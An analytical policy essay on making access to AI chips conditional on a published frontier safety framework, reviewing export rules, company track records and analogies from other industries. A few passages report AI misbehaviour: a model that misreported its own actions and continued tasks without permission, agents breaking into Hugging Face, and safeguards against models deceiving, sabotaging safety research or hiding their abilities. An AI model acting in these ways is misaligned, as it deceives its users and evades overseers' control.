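# Requiring a published frontier safety framework as a condition of access to AI chips

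## Safety frameworks, chip export licences and proposals to link them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Companies train and run those models on specialised chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States uses export controls to decide which foreign buyers may have these chips, mainly to keep computing capacity away from rival states and their armed forces. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed also using the controls to restrict chips to countries or companies that take precautions against the dangers of the AI they build.

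The most direct form of the idea is a framework condition, a term in a chip licence that obliges the recipient (the company that gets the chips, or the computing power they supply) to have a frontier safety framework, and perhaps to follow it. A fuller version adds duties to test models for dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents. The idea is attractive because AI companies badly want chips and governments have few other ways to influence developers abroad. However, the exporter would be allowing the sale in return for a document that is easy to write. "Exporter" here means the government that licenses the sale, although American regulations use the word for the company that ships the goods.

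### What a framework commits a company to

Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The company picks a kind of harm and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it considers the risk serious. It states in advance which safeguards it will have in place if a model reaches that threshold, or that it will call a halt. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed this pattern. If a model could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to give it stronger protection against persistent attempts to extract such help and against theft of its weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy.

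The "if" depends on a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could carry out acts such as building a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack, or give serious help to someone doing so. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) describes an early example, in which testers at RAND, an American research institute, played the part of attackers and used language models to plan a simulated biological attack. The models' answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than what the testers could find on the open internet. Models have improved so much since then that the finding is outdated, but the method shows a weakness of such tests. The result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers gave up sooner than a determined attacker would.

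An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its operator's limits. Evaluations are mostly meant to find such problems before they happen.

A company can produce all three kinds of document without changing its work or decisions, which is called paper compliance here. Real practice means following the framework even when that requires, for example, delaying a release or paying for safeguards. An outsider will struggle to tell the two apart for long stretches. While every model stays below the framework's thresholds, the framework requires little of the company beyond testing, and a company that means to honour it publishes much the same documents as one that does not. The difference becomes visible when a model crosses a threshold shortly before a planned launch.

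Publication alone is also becoming a weaker signal. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with published frameworks more than doubled during 2025, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A licence condition that required only publication would often ask for something the recipient had already done or was about to do.

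### How a chip licence works

In the United States, the seller, such as Nvidia, usually applies for the export licence. It files an application with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, and names the chips, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau and other agencies then review the application under a standard that depends on the chip and the destination. They normally grant the licence under a presumption of approval and refuse it under a presumption of denial. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. A framework condition would probably have the most effect in case-by-case review, because the decision is still open and a promise about safety could change it.

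Ordinary export licences are an awkward way to change how AI developers behave, because the licence holder is the chipmaker rather than the company that trains the models. Under the export regulations, the holder is responsible for the whole licence and must pass its conditions on in writing to the other parties they bind. A framework condition would therefore leave the chipmaker vouching for its customer's safety work, which it knows little about, in a sale it hopes to profit from.

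A second route deals with the recipient directly. Since 2007, as Gomes recounts, the United States has approved some foreign buyers as "validated end users", to whom American companies can ship designated goods without a separate licence each time. In October 2024 the Bureau opened a version for data centres. Operators would face a thorough review, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), and might have to describe their customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The host country would also have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure there. A framework condition fits this route better because the recipient makes the promise itself and could lose a standing privilege by breaking it. But many data centre operators only rent out computing power, so they have no models of their own to test for dangerous capabilities.

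In practice, a government can attach a wide range of conditions to an export licence. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Gomes notes that the legality of this arrangement is contested, but it suggests that American officials do not feel limited to conditions about security and customers.

The Bureau can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. It can also refuse the next application, or put the recipient on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. These measures mainly affect future shipments, and chips already in a data centre keep working. O'Keefe raises the same concern about sharing AI's benefits with poorer states, warning that a government could defect from the agreement and keep the computing power it had received. An exporter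 that delivers a whole allocation on the basis of a published framework gives up most of its leverage before anyone has had to apply the framework to a difficult case.

### Proposals to make chips conditional on safety

The best-known proposals apply the condition to states. O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, describes a club loosely modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Its members commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They also commit to coordinating measures, such as export controls on chips and cloud computing, to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two commitments.

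The domestic rules in this scheme would resemble a company's safety framework, but a government would write them. O'Keefe leaves their exact content open but suggests starting with evaluations for specific dangerous capabilities before a developer deploys a model. Clear rules would govern whether and how a developer could deploy a model with such capabilities, while models without them would fall outside the international scheme. An international body would send experts to inspect or evaluate members' compliance. Members would also review one another, and the most influential would use their intelligence services and diplomats as well. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion, which would end its access to frontier AI hardware and software.

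A year earlier, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) set out a similar bargain in more institutional detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, explicitly not firms or AI projects, against minimum standards of oversight. The organization would be modelled on the bodies that set common standards for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering controls. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to it.

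The proposal includes an option that would require a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law to gain certification. International sanctions often fail because each government would like the others to bear the cost of imposing them. Under this rule, enforcement would be the default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The proposal gives much less detail on the content of the standards. Its first recommendation is that regulators, companies and researchers work towards a consensus on minimum rules and model evaluations.

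If the condition applies to states, the exporting government doesn't have to judge companies' safety work, which it might do badly. The recipient's own regulator deals with the company and sees its secrets. Trager and colleagues expect this to reassure governments that fear leaks from their leading laboratories. But a condition on states treats all companies in a country alike. A careful company in an uncertified country loses access to chips, while a careless one in a certified country keeps it until its own government acts, which that government may not want to do. O'Keefe concedes that states may regulate their national champions leniently, and that his scheme works best where members regulate rigorously and in good faith. A condition on companies avoids relying on a lenient foreign regulator, but it requires the exporting government to judge each company's safety work.

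The third proposal, by Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is called a "safety-conditioned export framework", but its conditions apply to the chipmaker. A manufacturer that built auditable, tamper-resistant modules into its chips would gain access to more markets, and governments would gain a way to check on the chips wherever they went. The recipient would not have to publish a safety policy.

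Elsewhere in the paper he sketches something closer to a framework condition. An international body, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would verify how much computing power a developer had used in training, whether it had completed safety evaluations before deployment, and what limits it had declared on the model's use. A first failure would bring compulsory remedies and closer monitoring. If the failure continued, the developer would temporarily lose its certification. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and participating states could respond with export controls.

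Gomes admits that doing this kind of verification at scale without exposing a developer's secrets is still a research problem, and that older chips without the modules would stay in use for years. A more basic limit is that a secure chip can record that a certain workload ran on a certain date, but not whether the testers ran the right tests or tried hard enough to get an accurate result. A developer could therefore have a complete log of evaluations and still comply only on paper.

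He also gives a general reason to be wary of strict conditions. When governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, he argues, demand moves to informal channels, offshore providers and suppliers outside Western rules, where there is no oversight. His leading example is DeepSeek R1, the capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite severe restrictions on its hardware. This implies that meeting a framework condition has to be less burdensome for the recipient than going elsewhere. The burden of going elsewhere will differ a great deal between a company with a domestic supplier and one without.

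None of the three proposals would require the company receiving the chips to publish a frontier safety framework. The closest real case is probably G42, an Emirati company that had published one before the US government approved chip exports to it.

### What American rules require

The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, came closest to the idea in its official description, but it never took effect in practice. Many countries would have had a fixed allocation of chips, with a presumption of approval up to the limit and denial beyond it, and approved companies could have built data centres abroad without further licences. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials promised access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations".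 The conditions they described concerned security, namely safe storage for the most advanced models and protection against the diversion of chips. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

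The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, partly governs chip sales to China. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, with a total processing performance (the Bureau's measure) below 21,000. The rule replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of these chips from the United States to users in China or Macau, provided that the seller supplies nine certifications.

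Several of the licence conditions protect American supply. The seller must report how many of the chips it has sold at home and show that the export will delay no American order and divert no factory capacity from American customers. The total processing power it sends to China and Macau must be no more than half of what it has shipped to American users of the same product. Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips. The chips must not be used for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. The seller must submit the recipient's procedures for vetting customers, describe the recipient's physical security, and list any remote users from seven named countries, including China and Russia. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

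No certification requires a safety framework, a dangerous-capability evaluation or an AI incident report. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm note, tells sellers that recipients must in effect adopt a "compliance framework", meaning one for complying with export law.

Two of the certifications are nonetheless useful precedents. The first applies if the recipient rents out computing power. The seller must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the application, unless the Bureau agrees. American officials have therefore already written a chip licence condition that covers models trained on the chips, although it restricts who may hold a model without limiting the model's capabilities. The second is the laboratory requirement, under which the lab may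 have no ownership or financial stake in any party to the sale, may gain nothing from the export beyond its fee, and can lose its qualification at any time. A government that wanted independent checks on a recipient's model evaluations could borrow most of that language, although methods for measuring a chip's memory bandwidth are far more settled than methods for measuring how much a model could help with a bioweapon.

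The Bureau of Industry and Security also reserves the right to confirm the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", and has reason to. Morgan Lewis warns sellers that in recent enforcement cases a buyer's own assurances did not outweigh other signs that they were false. It is less clear that the Bureau has the capacity to review safety frameworks as well. It expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year, and estimated that the standard application takes an applicant just under 30 minutes. Assessing a safety framework and the test results behind it would take both the applicant and the Bureau far more work.

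The newest rule covers rented computing power. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security had held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country that it could not lawfully have bought. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 570 chips at the January rule's ceiling. Commercial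 recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

A data centre that starts to serve such customers above the threshold after the chips are delivered needs a licence at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already supply these customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The Bureau has in effect claimed some authority over how a foreign company uses chips it already has, and any continuing duty to follow a safety framework would also need such authority.

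The rule's summary sets out duties to investigate customers and their owners, a licence requirement for five more countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and reporting on shipments to American companies there. It includes no requirements for safety frameworks, model evaluations or AI incident reports. One passage puts pressure on states, somewhat as Trager and colleagues propose. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A government that acted against evasion could avoid these penalties even if it left its AI developers entirely unregulated.

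The Bureau of Industry and Security could require a framework without creating a new kind of licence, by adding a tenth certification to the January list. It could do this about as quickly as it wrote the first nine, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comment. The Bureau would need a national security or foreign policy reason for the new term, and it has already put much of one on record. It justified the November rule partly by the danger that models trained on American chips could help to develop weapons of mass destruction or disrupt computer networks, which are among the harms that frontier safety frameworks exist to prevent. Congress could also change the licence terms, and Morgan Lewis advised sellers to follow H.R. 6996, the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act, as one proposal that might ease or tighten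 them.

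## What AI companies have done after publishing frameworks

The best evidence of what a framework condition would change is the record of companies that adopted frameworks voluntarily or, since January 2026, under Californian law. Most companies that promised a framework published one, although nobody could penalise them for failing to. In two reasonably clear cases, a framework led a company to do something costly. But companies have launched models without safeguards that critics thought their frameworks required, and several have weakened commitments that looked likely to become expensive.

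### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and tracks frameworks. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields, summarizes the main terms. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and several companies published their frameworks in the days around that deadline.

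By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42. Six had published no comparable document: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

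The list seems to have grown little since. In June 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

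Requiring publication could therefore mainly affect the signatories that have not published a framework, three of which are Chinese, and companies that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It is harder to estimate how having a framework would change what these companies do, and the only evidence is what happened at companies that already have one.

### Launches that companies delayed or changed

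In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that its Responsible Scaling Policy required. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had developed classifiers to meet that standard. These programs scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, and in those cases it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

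This account comes from the company itself, which describes the costs as reasonable. It is fair evidence that a framework can speed up an affordable safeguard at a company that already takes the risk seriously, but it gives an exporter less evidence about a company that adopts a framework to get chips.

A stronger case came in August 2026, when OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest level for cyberattack capability in its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra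 and slowed its development until it had the right safeguards in place, which its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

In this case, OpenAI set a threshold in advance, tested a model against it and made an expensive decision based on the result. It acted because it could not show that the model was below the threshold, a stricter standard than waiting for proof that the model was above it. The framework was probably not the only cause. Other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, only weeks before, so the company already had good reason to be careful about cyberattacks. Less than two weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The framework was first published in 2023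 and may well have needed rewriting, but an exporter that had just seen it work would have had to assess a new text from scratch.

Companies have also held models back for reasons that seem to have little to do with their frameworks. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in spring 2026 because the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, the company brought together 50 organisations to find and patch such flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Yet the version of Anthropic's policy published that February had dropped its references to cyber operations. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model had been less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and had continued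 with tasks without asking permission. Most framework thresholds concern a model's capabilities rather than behaviour of this kind.

Most recently, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would take a six-week delay to strengthen its safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. The delay applies to pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from its framework nine months earlier, so it was probably not carrying out a written commitment.

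An exporter that credited frameworks with every delayed launch would overestimate their effect. Companies may hold a model back because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation, because staff press them to, or because they are sincerely concerned. Governments can also hold models back. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

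### Launches that critics say broke the rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in February 2025. That July it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's test results and known risks. The final version of its framework then dropped thresholds that had been in the draft. A year later the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A licence condition that required a published framework would have counted xAI as compliant throughout most of that year.

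The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, is more instructive because it concerns the wording of a framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, the company probably broke the law as well as its own policy, because SB 53 had required it to follow its framework since the start of the year.

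OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model.

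Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

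OpenAI may be reading the framework as its drafters intended, but it published its clarification the same week it needed it and judged for itself whether the model met the clarified test. A company under a framework condition would be in the same position unless the licence specified who settles such questions. The treatment of Astra six months later is also awkward for OpenAI, because Astra was slowed down when the dangerous capability could not be ruled out, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex was released on the basis of a proxy test that found no autonomy.

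### Commitments that companies have weakened

A company can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. The most closely studied revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The original policy, from September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework, and most later ones borrowed from it. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

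Version 3.0 removed that promise. Under it, Anthropic will maintain some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including the protections activated in May 2025. It recommends others for the whole industry but will not adopt them alone. These include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, which the earlier policy had presented as Anthropic's own obligation at higher capability levels. In return, the company promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals. It will grade itself on those goals but does not treat them as binding.

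Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped, and American policy favoured competitiveness over safety. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. According to a RAND report it cited, the strongest security standard was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

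In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative. They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and, in most cases, decides what to redact.

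Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's decision to drop its promise more favourably after looking at the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and followed it, it might have fallen behind less careful rivals. It could also have kept the promise and used an escape clause, a footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent ones. But that would have given it an incentive to play down the extra risk. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise openly to either option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

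The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board".

The Institute found that companies other than Anthropic had also backtracked, including Meta. It reported that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues had already noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that some commitments were weakening without a clear justification.

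Frequent revisions create a practical problem for a licence that requires a company to follow "its framework". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An exporter that read the first version before approving a shipment would have been relying on an outdated text within six weeks.

If companies weaken their frameworks because rivals are not bound by the same rules, a rule that bound all of them would remove that excuse. An export condition could do this only in part. It would cover foreign buyers but not American developers, the rivals that companies most often worry about, because American developers can buy the same chips at home without a licence.

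### Two attempts to score companies' conduct

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

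The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did best on commitments that served their interests or required little work. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

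A company that scored zero may still have acted, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence and may have good reasons to keep security measures private. High scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The first group of signatories averaged 69% and the second about 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. An exporter would need the same information to estimate the effect of a framework condition.

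The Future of Life Institute's index covers more of what companies do. Its July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for framework | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) |
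|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F (0.33) |

The four highest-ranked companies all have frameworks, but so does xAI, which ranks below two companies that have none. Publishing a framework may therefore be more a sign that a company already invests in safety than a cause of that investment. The grades are also an imperfect measure of safety practice, because the Institute cannot verify what companies say and assumes that their official reports are truthful. A few indicators measure other things, such as whether a company answered the Institute's own survey.

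The index also records how far companies had put their frameworks into effect, which may be the most useful detail for an exporter. Anthropic and Meta reported that they had fully implemented most of the measures in theirs. Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI were still implementing theirs, two and a half years after OpenAI first published a framework.

### G42 and the American chips

The closest case to a framework condition is that of G42, an Abu Dhabi company. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 and an assurance agreement that the two companies had developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. The agreement included terms on security, trade and responsible AI. G42 signed the Seoul commitments the following month and published its framework in February 2025. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports to G42 of chips equivalent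 to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

G42 says it had help with the framework from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management. The framework has the usual parts. It sets capability thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, and may later add autonomy and manipulation. It also defines four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security safeguards. A governance board oversees compliance and investigates breaches. G42 planned to set up the board and basic security in the first six months, expand its safeguards and adversarial testing over the next six, and refine the system after that. If the schedule began with publication, G42 was still in the second phase when the American approval arrived. Although the Commerce Department could have read the framework by then, it had not had a full year to see whether G42 followed it.

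G42 might have published its framework even if the United States had never controlled chip exports. It had already promised one at Seoul, with a deadline of February 2025, and it published on time alongside companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that needed no American export licence to obtain chips. But G42 did have a motive to look trustworthy in Washington, and the hope of an approval in November could have influenced a document written in February.

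There is also little sign that the framework won G42 the approval. The Commerce Department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. On the same day, it approved the same quantity of chips for Humain, a Saudi company that had not signed the Seoul commitments and is not on METR's list of published frameworks. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, faced the same American controls and signed the same commitments as G42, but had published no framework by December 2025. Dependence on American chips was evidently not enough to produce one. It may have mattered more for G42, which had a large American investor and an agreement with terms on responsible AI, but the sequence of dates is not enough to distinguish that influence from the effect of the Seoul deadline.

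Records of the negotiations could help to show whether American officials asked for a framework or G42 offered one. An exporter could more easily begin to check whether G42 follows its framework. The company promised annual transparency reports, the first of which would have been due around February 2026. Before approving another shipment, the Commerce Department could ask for that report, the results of G42's dangerous-capability evaluations and any findings of its governance board.

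## Results of similar conditions in other industries

Governments, trade associations and large customers have long required companies to adopt a safety or environmental management system before they can sell a product, join an association or win a contract. Many of these requirements are older than any frontier safety framework and cover thousands of sites, so researchers have been able to measure what companies did afterwards. They found that some companies changed a good deal and others hardly at all.

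### Why a company might write a plan and not follow it

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes rules that require each company to study its own risks, write a plan for limiting them and, in most schemes, follow the plan. The two usual kinds of rule instead tell companies what equipment to use or what result to achieve. Management-based regulation suits problems where the regulator can't easily measure the result, and where companies differ too much or change too fast for one technical rule to fit them all. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Nobody can directly measure how far a company has lowered the chance of a catastrophe, and safeguards that were adequate for last year's models may be inadequate for this year's.

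Regulating a company is difficult because it knows more than the regulator and has different aims. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's choice in two stages. The company first decides whether to pay the cost of planning or risk a penalty, P1, for having no plan. If it plans, it learns M, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and then either carries it out or risks a second penalty, P2.

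If M is positive, the company will follow its plan voluntarily, and the regulator only has to make it plan. If M is negative, the company will follow the plan only when P2 is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a company with too little reason either to plan or to carry out the plan, so the regulator has to enforce both. A chip licence that required only publication would have a P1 and no P2. It might lead a company to adopt safeguards that it finds cheap or useful after studying them, but it would give the company no new reason to delay a valuable launch.

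Raising P2 can also discourage companies from planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the company to adopt it at a cost of $2 million. The expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would choose not to plan. An AI developer whose licence obliged it to act on its own dangerous-capability evaluations would have a similar reason to put little effort into eliciting those capabilities. Coglianese and Lazer propose making the planning open enough for the regulator to evaluate the underlying data itself.

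The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a related problem in 1977. Organisations adopt the policies and offices that outsiders expect because these bring legitimacy, but keep them separate from daily work where they would interfere with it. This is known as decoupling. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that symbolic adoption can come from naivety as well as deliberate deception. Decoupling makes penalties a less complete remedy than the two-stage model implies, since a decoupled company may respond to a threat by improving only its documents.

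### Poor plans and safer meat

American food regulation shows that the quality of a safety plan may be a poor guide to its results. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, set a limit at each point where they could control a hazard, and decide in advance what to do if they exceeded a limit. Frontier safety frameworks have a similar if-then structure.

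The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly under 1% of the total, and found significant violations in 44. Of those 44, 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Inspectors were present at every plant and could judge whether it followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

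The Food and Drug Administration ran a similar scheme for seafood with far fewer inspectors. It visited each processor once a year and examined one product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years into the scheme, most processors still had plans that broke the rules.

Yet the meat became safer. After the rules took effect, the Department of Agriculture found Salmonella about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. The combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that federal officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes. The department had also set its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli and tested samples against them, so plants had a reason to improve even if their plans were poor.

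An exporter would have much less information than the Department of Agriculture did, because it would not have inspectors on the recipient's premises every day and could not take a sample that shows how likely a model is to cause a disaster.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the Seoul commitments more closely, because the companies designed it themselves. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

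The codes left companies to choose their own targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote in about 2000.

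King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which manufacturing plants above a certain size must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

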